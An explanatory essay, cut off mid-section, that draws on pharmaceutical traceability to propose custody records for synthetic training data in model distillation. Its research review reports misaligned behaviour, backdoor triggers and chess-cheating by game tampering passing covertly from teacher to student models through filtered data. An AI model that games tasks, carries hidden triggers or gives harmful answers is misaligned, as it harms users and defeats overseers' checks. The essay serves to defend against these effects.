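# Chain of custody records for synthetic training data: what drug traceability teaches about model distillation

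## Why does it matter which model generated the training data?

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model generates. Developers use it to train a newer model on an older model's best outputs, or to make a small, cheap model that does most of what a large one does. A custody record for synthetic data documents how a model generated the data, who has held it since, what they did to it, and which models trained on it. Often no such record exists, and months later nobody can tell which model produced which file. The medicines trade had a similar problem with drugs whose history nobody could reconstruct, and addressed it with serial numbers, ownership documents and factory records for each batch. It is debatable how well those records worked for medicines and how much of the method carries over to data.

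Suppose a company wants a small model that answers questions about tax forms. Its engineers ask a large general-purpose model 50,000 questions, save the answers, and train the small model to reproduce them. This is called distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Both models start as base models, which developers pretrain on an enormous body of text, and are then fine-tuned, which means trained for a shorter round on narrower data. It matters a good deal whether the teacher and student share a base model. It also matters which checkpoint of the teacher produced the answers. A checkpoint is one saved, exact version of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Vendors update their products, so a single product name may cover many checkpoints. If the engineers collected their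 answers over six weeks, two or three checkpoints may have produced them.

Provenance, lineage and chain of custody all refer to the history of such a dataset, but they differ in what they cover. Provenance is where a piece of data originally came from and how it was made. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, uses the word in much this sense. For one tax answer, the provenance is a checkpoint, a prompt, some settings and a date. Lineage is the sequence of sources and transformations that links a dataset or model to its ancestors. It runs further back, from the answers to the teacher model, then to the teacher's base model and the text that model was trained on. The custody record includes all of that and adds the handling. It would show, for example, that an engineer deleted 4,000 bad answers, a contractor merged the rest with a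 purchased file, and two models then trained on the mixture. A company can have excellent provenance for a file on the day it is created and still not know, after such a merge, which lines that provenance describes.

Hohensinner and colleagues worry about teacher models whose own training data are secret. Biases and proprietary material can then pass from teacher to student, adding a second layer of uncertainty about sources. A sceptic could reply that we can just inspect the data.

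### Would it be enough to read the data?

The origin of the 50,000 tax answers can matter even if they are all accurate, polite and unobjectionable. A developer could catch many defects by reading a sample and filtering the rest, without any record of which model wrote them, but these checks can miss some defects. The main evidence for this is a paper by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) in *Nature*. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a student model can acquire a behavioural trait of its teacher from data that have no meaningful connection to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning.

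In each of their experiments, the researchers give a copy of a reference model some trait, either by fine-tuning or with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed ahead of every conversation. In the best-known case, they use a system prompt to tell the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They then ask this copy, the teacher, for something unrelated to the trait, such as a continuation of a list of numbers, and filter out every completion containing anything except numbers in the requested format. Finally, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the reference model, the student, on the remaining completions. They never give the student the instruction about owls.

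The reference model was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Each teacher produced 30,000 completions. The filter removed between 23% and 38% of them, and the researchers kept a random 10,000 of the rest. They then asked the student to name its favourite animal in one word, using 50 different wordings of the question. Before training, the student named the owl in 12% of its answers. Once it had trained on the owl teacher's numbers, the share was above 60%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that had not been told to favour an animal showed no comparable shift. Numbers from teachers with other favourites did not raise the rate for the target animal and often lowered it. The same thing happened for all five animals and all five trees in the main experiment, and again when the teachers produced short pieces of Python code instead of numbers.

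The follow-up experiment matters more than the one on owls because it tested a harmful trait. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on computer code with security holes. Earlier work had shown that this narrow training makes a model broadly misaligned, so that it gives hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions. The misaligned teacher then generated number sequences, and this time the filter also removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. A student trained on the filtered sequences gave misaligned answers to neutral prompts such as "hey I feel bored" almost 10% of the time. Unmodified GPT-4.1 gave none, and the control students stayed below 1%. One control teacher had trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts that openly asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Neither that teacher nor its student became misaligned.

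The researchers repeated this with reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer, on grade-school mathematics problems. They dropped every trace that had a wrong answer or that a second model judged even mildly suspect. About 8% of the student's free-form answers were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder, compared with under 1% for controls.

The filter could have missed a few visible signs of misalignment in the reasoning traces, since it removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's traces, against 12% and 23% for the two control teachers. This is much less likely for the number data, which could contain only 16 different characters, none of them letters. A language model prompted to spot the trait in the data did no better than chance, and showing a model the same examples in its prompt, without training, never shifted its answers. Shuffling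 the numbers greatly weakened the effect, which suggests that the signal depends partly on their order.

Other groups have since looked for the signal by eye and by machine and found little. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a simple classifier to separate a panda teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that even an investigator who traced a student's misbehaviour to the right subset of the data would not see how the two are related. Traits can also pass through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), they passed through apparently faithful paraphrases of existing text despite heavy filtering, though only two of five traits passed strongly and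 no human raters checked the paraphrases for faithfulness.

So a developer can inspect the tax answers very carefully and still train an unwanted trait into the student. A fact about the teacher would have warned the developer, but the file doesn't include it. Cloud and colleagues likewise conclude that safety evaluations may need to cover where models and training data came from as well as how the models behave.

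### Why the base model matters

It is strange that numbers should carry a trait at all, and the explanation shows what a record would have to contain. Picture a model's weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the point in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces a loss, which is a measure of how far the outputs are from the target. Giving the teacher its trait moves the teacher a little way from its starting point. Now put a student at the same starting point and let it take one small step towards imitating the teacher, on any inputs whatever. Cloud and colleagues prove that, if the teacher's own step was small enough and barring one exceptional case,

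$$\mathcal{L}_T(\theta_S^{\varepsilon}) < \mathcal{L}_T(\theta_S^{0})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_T$ is the loss that the teacher's training reduced (say, one that rewards naming owls), $\theta_S^{0}$ and $\theta_S^{\varepsilon}$ are the student's weights before and after the imitation step, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the teacher's step. In words, the student gets better at the teacher's task without training on it. The exception is when the student's step is exactly at right angles to the teacher's, which in practice someone would have to engineer.

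The proof requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Before the teacher acquired its trait, the two were the same model, so training the student to imitate the teacher would have changed nothing. Once the teacher has the trait, imitation corrects only the difference that the trait made. If the two start from different weights, imitation also has to correct all the other differences between them, and to a first approximation the student's training step is the same as if the teacher had never acquired the trait.

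This theorem covers only a single training step on the teacher's complete output probabilities, whereas real distillation takes many steps on sampled and filtered text. It helps explain the experimental results but doesn't predict how large the effect will be. Its condition that the teacher and student share a starting point does match what the researchers saw. When they paired different models as teacher and student, the trait mostly failed to pass. GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably transmit it to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and most pairings of different OpenAI models failed too.

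The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which transmitted to each other. According to an interview with an OpenAI developer that Cloud and colleagues cite, these two models started from the same initialization, while GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano did not. Product names are therefore an unreliable guide to which models are related, so a dataset's record has to identify the base model, and preferably the checkpoint, not just "GPT-4.1" or "GPT-4o". The researchers had to rely on a remark in an interview to learn of this relationship, because outsiders cannot determine it from the names alone.

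Models may be related even if they don't share a base model. In a toy version of the experiment, Cloud and colleagues used small networks that classify handwritten digits. A student with a different starting point from its teacher learned nothing from the teacher's irrelevant outputs. When the student was first trained to imitate the teacher's initial state, part of the effect returned. This kind of imitation is distillation, which developers do constantly. If the toy result also holds for language models, which has not yet been shown, a model's ancestry should include earlier rounds of distillation as well as its base model.

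### How far the result holds

The original experiments had clear limits. The traits were simple, the prompts bore little resemblance to commercial use, and the results were uneven in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In Qwen2.5-7B, preferences for a few animals, such as cats and penguins, transferred strongly, but most hardly transferred at all. A small number of later papers have examined each of these limits, and their findings differ.

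The effect has replicated reasonably well. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed it in Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to politicians. After training on the corresponding teacher's numbers, one student answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time, compared with about 0.06% for a control. But Ministral 8B showed almost no effect on any trait, and nobody yet knows why. Some students even became less likely to choose an animal after training on numbers from the teacher that favored it.

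Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) posed a sharper challenge in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size is set by the rank. They found that transfer peaked at middling ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named the wolf up to 50% of the time with that prompt and about 13% of the time without it, against a baseline of 9%. On this evidence, subliminal learning looked fragile and of little practical concern, since a developer could avoid it by training properly.

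The claim about full fine-tuning turned out to be wrong. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate (the size of the training steps) separately for each rank, and the peak in the middle disappeared. The smallest add-ons transmitted the trait most strongly. With 25,800 examples from a cat teacher, a student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 distinct examples, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly, but repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect. Half a million short examples is not unusual for a synthetic dataset.

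Feng and colleagues infer that an audit of synthetic data has to cover how the data will be used, since the same file can have almost no effect under one training set-up and a large effect under another. Even an accurate label on the file therefore cannot establish whether it is safe, so the record also has to include how each student model was trained on it.

One account of the mechanism made the limit to simple traits look principled. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the owl instruction acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, a fixed nudge added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar nudge. This helps explain why preferences for some animals did not transfer, since the vectors for those animals could not shift the model's answers directly either. It also helps explain why a nudge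 from one model does little in another, since different models represent the same concept differently. The account would also suggest that only traits as simple as a nudge can transfer.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, show that more than this can pass from teacher to student. They fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in strings of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and trained a student on the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, higher than with the best steering vector they could find. In another experiment, the teacher had a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only on a trigger) that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on numbers the teacher generated answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. A third teacher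 cheated at a chess task that a model can win only by tampering with the game. Its student attempted to cheat in 58% of episodes, compared with 11% for the untouched model.

In all of these transfers the student fell short of its teacher, and some transfers required more than text. When the skill was predicting the output of a small random neural network, the student learned part of the function from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, but none of it from the words alone. A developer distilling its own model has those probabilities, while a customer who buys answers usually gets only the text, so the custody record should also state whether the student was trained on the probabilities. Even with these limits, it seems much less likely that only harmless quirks can transfer this way than it did when the *Nature* paper appeared.

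A trait can also persist beyond the first student model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports three chains of ten generations in which each model started as a fresh copy of the same base and trained only on its predecessor's numbers. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 56% after one generation and was still 21% at the tenth, while the untrained base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The exact rates describe only these chains, since the researchers chose two of the teachers because a large share of their output passed the filter. When the default system prompt was removed, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but a measurement of their internal activity still detected the shift on every prompt. A behavioural test run without the system prompt would therefore have missed the trait. A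 record naming only these students' immediate teacher would have identified a model that had itself acquired the trait from another model's numbers.

A developer who always picks a teacher with a different base model still has reason to worry. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between base models even when the training data consisted of numbers. They also review a related effect called phantom transfer, in which a teacher's filtered answers to everyday instructions pass a preference to students from another model family. Follow-up work attributes this to faint traces of meaning in the text, which attentive readers can often detect. There seem to be two routes, a strong one between models with the same base that leaves no readable trace in the data, and another between models with different bases that depends on the text's meaning. Knowing which model generated the data helps an auditor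 decide what to look for in both cases.

A custody record may need to name models other than the generator. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student model only on its own outputs, which a judge model scored, and report that the judge's hidden trait reached the student through the scores. Models also grade or select examples for many synthetic datasets, and this result suggests that a record omitting those models would be incomplete.

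At least one defence against traits that a student model inherits from its teacher still depends on provenance records. Most proposed defences require the defender to know which trait to look for, but the unknown traits are the worrying ones. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this requirement. It fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compares the resulting changes in the weights. The datasets teach different skills, but the teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, so the method favours directions in which the changes agree and discounts those in which they vary. It recovered animal preferences without any labels, and the researchers could then suppress the preference with almost no loss in the student's other performance. Whether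 it works for subtler traits is still open, because its guarantee assumes that the trait passes more uniformly than any skill does. The method also requires several datasets that the defender knows came from the same teacher, so a developer whose synthetic files carry no record of which model generated them cannot use it.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with hidden traits

A teacher model that has seen the questions in a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, can pass them on in its outputs and inflate the student's score. Some providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so a developer who does not know which model generated the data cannot tell which licence terms apply. Experiments also become hard to repeat once a model is gone. When van der Weijden and colleagues set out to reproduce the owl results, OpenAI no longer offered the GPT-4.x fine-tuning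 service used to produce them.

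## How do serial numbers, pedigrees and batch records trace a medicine?

The medicines trade keeps three separate kinds of record. A serial number identifies an individual saleable package. A pedigree lists a drug's successive owners from the manufacturer to the pharmacy. A batch record documents how the manufacturer made, tested and released one batch. One record is rarely a substitute for another. For example, an inspector cannot judge the quality of tablets from a valid serial number or find a stolen bottle from a flawless batch record.

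Following one bottle is the easiest way to see how the records fit together. Suppose a US company makes a blood-pressure tablet, sells it in bottles of 100, and gives one batch the lot number K2207.

### Making the batch

The company already has a master record for the tablet, which sets out the ingredients, the instructions and the acceptable limits for the output. For each batch, staff copy the master record and fill in what they did. *Batch production and control records* (1978), in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, says that each batch record must include dates, weights, laboratory results, specimens of the labels, the specific machines used, and the people who performed and checked each significant step. The record must also identify the batch of every ingredient, so if the starch in K2207 turns out to be bad, the company can look up which delivery it came from.

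Many steps require two people. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires a second person to examine each container of an ingredient sent to manufacturing and confirm that the quality control unit released it and that its weight matches the batch record. One person then adds the ingredient while another verifies it. Where automated equipment does the work, one person is enough. Under a comparable rule for synthetic data, that exception would cover nearly all of the work, since software does almost everything in a generation run.

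The quantities also have to add up. Suppose the recipe calls for 200 kg of powder and each tablet should weigh 250 mg. The powder could make 800,000 tablets at most, which is the theoretical yield. If the press turns out 792,000, the percentage of theoretical yield is

$$\frac{792{,}000}{800{,}000}\times 100\% = 99\%$$

Staff make this calculation at the end of each appropriate phase, from manufacturing to packaging, and someone else checks it. A low figure could mean a spill, a theft or powder left in a machine. A figure above 100% probably means that the tablets are too light, somebody misweighed an ingredient, or tablets from an earlier batch were still in the equipment.

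Before the company releases the batch, its quality control unit must review and approve the whole record. Under the eCFR's *Production record review*, the company must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, including a yield outside the limits in the master record, even if the batch has already gone out. The investigation must also cover other batches and products that the same fault may have affected. When the batch ships, section 211.196 of the same regulations requires a distribution record with the customer's name and address, the date, the quantity and the lot number.

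The yield check measures how much material went in and came out, but doesn't identify the material. A wrong ingredient of the right weight still leaves the yield at 99%. The contaminated heparin that reached patients in 2007 and 2008 had entered the factory as an apparently ordinary ingredient.

The manufacturer keeps the batch record. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US, can read it, but pharmacists normally don't see it. Only the lot number travels with the bottle, and it is useful only while the manufacturer keeps the record and is willing or required to look it up.

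### Numbering the bottles

The 792,000 tablets fill 7,920 bottles, which so far share one identifier, K2207. On the packaging line, each bottle gets its own serial number. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA), which became law in November 2013, has required this of manufacturers since 2017, although the FDA delayed enforcement by a year. The requirement applies to the package, the smallest container the manufacturer intends for individual sale to a pharmacy, so the tablets inside each bottle don't get their own numbers.

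FDA's *Product Identifiers Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* (2021) sets out the four fields of the US product identifier. They have to appear both in readable print and in a square two-dimensional barcode. For one bottle of K2207 they might be:

| Field | Example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| National Drug Code | 12345-678-90 | The company, the product, and the package size and type |
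| Serial number | 7H2K90QX4T | The individual bottle, in combination with the drug code (up to 20 characters) |
| Lot number | K2207 | The batch |
| Expiry date | 2028-05 | When the drug expires |

The packing line puts 48 bottles in a case and 55 cases on a pallet. A sealed case that contains one product from one lot also gets a product identifier. Software can record which bottles went into each case and which cases went onto each pallet, which is called aggregation. A wholesaler can then scan the pallet once and infer that it has received 2,640 particular bottles. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, which contains the DSCSA, requires the FDA to define when companies may rely on this inference, because otherwise they would have to open every case and scan every bottle. The inference depends on accurate packing data. If a packer replaces a damaged bottle after the scan and forgets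 to update the file, every later owner will have a record of a bottle it never received.

Companies that buy drugs, repackage them and sell them under new labels must give each new package its own identifier. They must also keep, for at least six years, records linking that identifier to the original manufacturer's. Without this rule, tracing would stop at the repackager.

A pharmacy or wholesaler that is suspicious of a bottle can send its identifier to the manufacturer, which has 24 hours to say whether it put that identifier on a package. By law, the manufacturer may answer through a secure database but must also respond to requests that arrive by other means. If the identifier doesn't match, the manufacturer must treat the product as suspect and investigate.

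US law requires these checks only in certain situations. A wholesaler must verify returned drugs before reselling them, by the case if it is still sealed and otherwise by the bottle. A pharmacy investigating a suspect product must verify three packages or 10% of them, whichever is more, so with 50 suspect bottles it must check five. It does not have to check the number on an ordinary bottle before dispensing from it. A match shows only that the manufacturer issued the number, so a counterfeit with a number copied from a genuine bottle would also match.

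### The 1987 pedigree and its gaps

Congress tried to trace drugs by ownership before the US adopted serial numbers. It took this approach in the Prescription Drug Marketing Act of 1987, signed in April 1988, after finding a secondary wholesale market so tangled that it prevented "even routine knowledge" of where drugs came from. Some of the stock was free samples, some had come cheaply through hospitals, and some had returned from abroad after unknown handling.

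The Act required wholesalers to give their buyers a statement of the drug's earlier sales, soon known as a pedigree. It exempted manufacturers and "authorized distributors of record", wholesalers with an ongoing relationship with the manufacturer. The FDA reported to Congress in *The Prescription Drug Marketing Act* in 2001 that, when the Act passed, people thought most drugs moved in a straight line from the manufacturer through an authorized distributor to the pharmacy, in which case the exemption would do little harm. But smaller wholesalers also bought discounted drugs and sold them back to the large authorized distributors.

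Suppose the manufacturer sells a drug to A, an authorized distributor. A sells it to B, which isn't authorized, B sells it to C, which is, and C sells it to D, which isn't. When D sells the drug to a pharmacy, it has to provide a pedigree, but the industry's practice was to go back only as far as the last authorized distributor, C. The pedigree therefore omits A and B. If B mixed in counterfeits, the pharmacy couldn't learn from the pedigree that B had ever owned the drug.

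FDA's *Prescription Drug Marketing Act (PDMA) Requirements* (2006) confirms that C kept its exemption even for drugs it had bought from B, an unauthorized wholesaler. C had to keep B's pedigree on file for three years but did not have to show it to D. Pharmacies had no express duty to check that a pedigree was accurate.

A 1999 FDA rule would have required every pedigree to go back to the manufacturer and include the lot number, but a wholesaler cannot list earlier sales that its supplier is free to withhold. Industry representatives warned that the rule could put as many as 4,000 smaller wholesalers out of the prescription drug business. The FDA postponed it until December 2006, and a federal court blocked it that month. According to the FDA's *Backgrounder re: RxUSA Wholesale, Inc. v. HHS* (2010), a pedigree could still start with the last authorized distributor, and the agency would not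 act against a wholesaler merely for leaving out the lot number. Without that number, a buyer could not match a pedigree to a particular batch or bottle.

For more than twenty years, US law required a record of a drug's ownership but allowed that record to restart partway through the supply chain. This exemption went to the companies that handled most of the trade, as five large wholesalers made 90% of prescription drug sales. A custody record for synthetic data would have the same weakness if large, trusted vendors could sell datasets without disclosing where they got them.

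### Tracing on request

The DSCSA stopped authorized distributors from passing on a drug without its papers. It also changed what "authorized" means. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer is authorized if it has a valid FDA registration, and a wholesaler or pharmacy if it has the required licence. Since 2015, these companies have had to trade only with authorized partners.

The seller now gives the buyer two documents. The transaction information lists the drug and its strength, the drug code, the container size, the number of containers, the lot number, the dates, and the names and addresses of both parties. In the transaction statement, the seller declares that it is authorized, that it bought from an authorized company and received the same documents from it, and that it has systems for verifying drugs. It also declares that it did not knowingly ship a suspect drug or provide false information.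 Because of the word "knowingly", a wholesaler deceived by its supplier can sign in good faith, so the statement is better evidence of the seller's honesty than of the drug's authenticity.

Until 2023 the seller also had to provide a transaction history listing every earlier sale back to the manufacturer, which was roughly what the 1999 rule had called for. A wholesaler that had bought directly from the manufacturer could leave out the lot number and the date of the first sale. A footnote in FDA's *DSCSA Exemptions from Section 582(g)(1)* (2024) confirms that the duty to provide and receive this history ended on 27 November 2023. When a pharmacy buys a bottle of K2207 today, the documents must name the company that sold it the bottle but need not name any earlier seller.

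The law replaced the full history with more detailed records that stay with the companies that hold them. Transaction information must now be electronic and include the product identifier of every package. The FDA recommends a common data format for it, EPCIS, in *DSCSA Implementation and Readiness Efforts for 2023* (2022). Each company must also have systems to help promptly gather the records of earlier sales when a federal or state official requests them for a recall or an investigation of a suspect drug. An authorized trading partner can also request them if it is investigating a suspect drug or helping an official with such a request.

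Suppose an official wants to trace the bottle with serial number 7H2K90QX4T. The pharmacy has a record of buying it from a wholesaler. The wholesaler has records of buying it from the manufacturer and selling it to the pharmacy. The manufacturer has records of issuing the serial number and selling the bottle to the wholesaler. The official links these records, using the serial number to check that they all refer to the same bottle.

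This has an advantage over a document that travels with the drug, because buyer and seller each hold a record of the same sale and an investigator can compare the two. It also lets companies keep their suppliers confidential until someone has a reason to ask, which AI developers would probably want as well. But the drug's history can be assembled only if every company in the chain has kept accurate records and answers the request. The law requires them to keep transaction records for six years. In 2024 companies were still reporting missing and erroneous data to the FDA, and small pharmacies are exempt from some of the requirements until November 2027, according to FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*.

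The US system also tracks ownership rather than possession, so "chain of custody" is a slightly misleading name for it. It defines a transaction as a change of owner. A warehouse company that stores bottles without buying them needs a licence, but receiving them generates no transaction information, and neither does a transfer within one corporate group. If developers copied this rule, the record would omit the contractor in the earlier example who merged the tax answers with a purchased file, because the contractor never owned the data.

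### Checking packs out in Europe

The European Union concentrated on the moment when the patient gets the medicine. Its rules, set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016), have applied in most member states since February 2019. A European pack has much the same fields as the US bottle, plus a national reimbursement number where a country requires one. A randomization algorithm must generate the serial number, and the chance of guessing a valid one must be below one in 10,000.

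Before the manufacturer releases a pack for sale, the company that holds the marketing licence must make sure the pack's number is in a shared system of databases, called repositories. Each country has a repository that serves it, and a central hub passes queries between them. Non-profit bodies set up by drug companies run the system, and manufacturers pay for it.

At the counter, the pharmacist checks that nobody has tampered with the packaging and scans the barcode. The pack counts as authentic if the repository contains an active identifier with the same product code and serial number. The pharmacist then deactivates the identifier and hands over the medicine. The repository must answer at least 95% of queries in under 300 milliseconds, excluding internet delays. If it finds no active match, it raises an alert for possible falsification, unless its records show that the pack is recalled,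 withdrawn or due for destruction. A pharmacist who has reason to think that a pack is not authentic must not supply it.

Deactivation mainly helps catch copied numbers. Suppose a counterfeiter copies the number from one genuine pack onto 500 fakes. A US manufacturer asked to verify any of these packs would find a match, though it might grow suspicious if enough people asked. In the EU, the first of the 501 packs to reach a pharmacy counter passes and its number is deactivated, so the other 500 set off alerts. The first pack may well be a fake, in which case a patient has already taken it home and the genuine pack is among those that fail. But the authorities know that something is wrong, and the other 500 packs don't reach patients.

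Pharmacists make mistakes and customers fail to turn up, so the regulation lets a pharmacy reactivate a pack's number. The pharmacy must do this within ten days and on the same premises. The pack must not be expired, already supplied to a patient, or listed in the system as recalled or stolen. Without these limits, someone could use reactivation to put a used number back into circulation.

The EU system shows much less about who has owned a pack, which is what a pedigree records. Wholesalers must verify returned packs and those that come from outside the manufacturer's own distribution network. A pack that goes from the manufacturer through its appointed distributor to a pharmacy may not need to be scanned on the way. The repository logs every operation on a serial number and the user who performed it, but it has no record of an owner who performs no operation.

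Repackaging also loses some detail. The repackaging company tells the hub which old serial numbers went into a run and which new ones came out, and the hub links the two sets by batch. An investigator could learn that a new pack came from one of several hundred old ones without learning which. For a dataset that has been mixed and divided, a link between sets may be the only record anyone can keep, but it is still much better than no record.

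### Recalling the batch

Eight months after release, a laboratory test finds that tablets from lot K2207 dissolve too slowly. The company checks the batch record to see which delivery supplied the binder, the ingredient that holds the tablet together. It searches its other batch records for that delivery and finds it in lot K2208 and in one lot of a different product. Testing may clear these two lots, but the company cannot assume they are fine, so the recall may grow from one lot to three. Serial numbers don't help at this stage because they only tell bottles apart, and the bottles share the fault.

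Next the company uses its distribution records to find the customers who received each lot, and sends them a notice with the drug codes and lot numbers. The wholesalers set aside what they have left and pass the notice to the pharmacies they supplied. With package-level records, a wholesaler can alert only the pharmacies that bought bottles from lot K2207, rather than everyone who ever ordered the drug. The pharmacist can then find the remaining bottles by the lot number on the label. If officials ask for records during the recall, manufacturers and wholesalers normally have 24 hours to respond, and pharmacies have two business days.

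The company also has to decide with the FDA how far down the chain the recall should go. A recall for a minor fault may stop at wholesalers or pharmacies, but one for a dangerous fault should reach patients. Federal tracing records do not extend that far, because the law does not count dispensing to a patient as a transaction and so requires no transaction information for it. US pharmacists often count tablets from a large bottle into a small vial, and the tracing law does not require them to note which bottle the tablets came from. Unless the pharmacy recorded the lot anyway, it cannot tell which patients received tablets from lot K2207 and would have to warn everyone who received the drug while that lot was in stock.

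In the EU, the company that holds the marketing licence also has to deactivate the number of every recalled pack and mark the packs as recalled in the repositories for the countries concerned. If a pharmacy misses the notice and leaves a pack on the shelf, the scan at the counter will then fail when somebody tries to dispense it. This check can't catch packs that patients have already taken home, because nobody will scan them again.

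## What would an equivalent record for synthetic data contain?

A custody record for synthetic data could have much the same parts as the records for medicines. A generation record would describe how a model produced the data, as a batch record describes how a factory made a batch of medicine. A content hash would identify each file, as a serial number identifies a package, and transfer records would serve as the pedigree. The record would also need a training entry for each model, listing what it trained on. Medicine records have no equivalent because a medicine's chain of custody ends with the patient, whereas a student model often generates training data for the next student.

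Suppose a company fine-tunes its base model, M, into a teacher, T, that answers questions about tax forms. T generates 2,000,000 question-and-answer examples, and the company keeps 1,200,000 of them in 12 shards (fixed files of 100,000 examples each). It buys another 800,000 examples from a vendor, whose teacher, B, has a different base model, N. It then trains a fresh copy of M on both sets to make a student, S1. A year later, S1 generates 500,000 examples, and the company trains another fresh copy of M on those to make a second student, S2.

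### The generation record

The record for T's run might look like this, with every entry invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | T, with a hash of its weights |
| Base model | M, with a hash of its weights |
| System prompt | Full text of the standing instruction |
| Prompt source | 40,000 customer questions, each asked 50 times, with a hash of the question file |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.8, at most 600 tokens, a seed for each request |
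| Software | Name and version of the program that ran the model, type of processor, numerical precision |
| Filters | Drop duplicates, answers over 400 words and answers that cite a non-existent form |
| Counts | 2,000,000 generated, 1,200,000 kept, 790,000 rejected, 10,000 unaccounted for |
| Output saved | Text only, without the model's probabilities |
| Dates and staff | 2 to 13 March, one shard a day, with the names of the operator and reviewer |
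| Known deviations | An older software version ran for three hours on 8 March (shard 7) |

A product name can't replace the checkpoint hash, because the company may update T and keep the name. A program computes the hash by running the whole checkpoint file through a fixed formula, usually SHA-256, which produces a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, so the hash changes when T is updated.

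Only someone with the weights can compute this hash. A customer who buys answers through a vendor's online service has only a product name, perhaps a version date, and whatever else the vendor discloses. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) covers this case in its minimum elements for an AI "software bill of materials", an ingredient list for an AI system. An author who doesn't have the model file should mark the hash as unknown. This is more useful than a blank, which a later reader could mistake for an oversight.

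The system prompt belongs in the record because two teachers can have identical weights. Cloud and colleagues' owl teacher and the harmless control, for example, would have had the same checkpoint hash, and only the system prompt would have distinguished them.

Prompts have histories as well. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied how public fine-tuning datasets descend from one another and found that Caco-1.3M, a reasoning dataset, had inherited 37.95% of the problems in Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The problems came in with two other datasets; Caco-1.3M's builders had never added the benchmark itself. A record of the answers alone would miss this contamination because it is in the questions.

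The sampling settings matter because the same model can give different answers to the same question. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token, and the seed fixes the random choices. An investigator would need both for a replay check, which reruns a model on recorded inputs to test whether it could have produced the recorded outputs.

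If a model had graded the answers, the record would list that model's checkpoint under filters, because Kim and Choi found that a judge's hidden trait can pass to a student through the judge's scores.

The counts work like the yield check on tablets. The company can account for

$$\frac{1{,}200{,}000+790{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000}\times 100\% = 99.5\%$$

of T's output. The other 10,000 examples may have a dull explanation, such as a server that crashed before saving a file. But some of them may have reached a training set without passing the filters, so the company should investigate and add what it finds to the record. The figure of 2,000,000 has to come from a separate source, such as the server's own count of requests. If staff get the total by adding up the kept and rejected examples, the sums will always balance.

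The rejection count is worth keeping even when nothing is missing. Cloud and colleagues' filter removed far more of the reasoning traces from the misaligned teacher than from the control teachers. A developer who saw only the surviving traces would have missed one of the few visible signs that something was wrong with the teacher.

### Identifying the shards

The company identifies each of the 12 shards by a hash of its file. This fixes one weakness of serial numbers, which a counterfeiter can copy onto a fake. If someone attaches shard 7's hash to different data, anyone who recomputes the hash will see that it doesn't match.

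However, a file's hash changes if an engineer sorts the examples, saves them in another format or adds a blank line, even though the examples are the same. The company can reduce this problem by fixing one format and one order, and by hashing each example separately as well. A hash also doesn't show where a file came from. The generation record links the file to its source, but the record's author could be mistaken or lying, which is why signatures and tamper-evident logs matter.

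Croissant, a common format for describing machine-learning datasets, already has a place for these identifiers. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) strongly recommends a SHA-256 hash for every file in a versioned dataset but doesn't require one. Two of the values in the specification's opening example are 32 characters long, half the correct length. Mistakes like this are easy to make and will persist unless software checks the hashes against the files.

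### Transfers and training

A transfer record covers a handover, a filtering step, a merge or a split. It lists the hashes and counts of what went in and what came out, along with the operation, the date and the people responsible.

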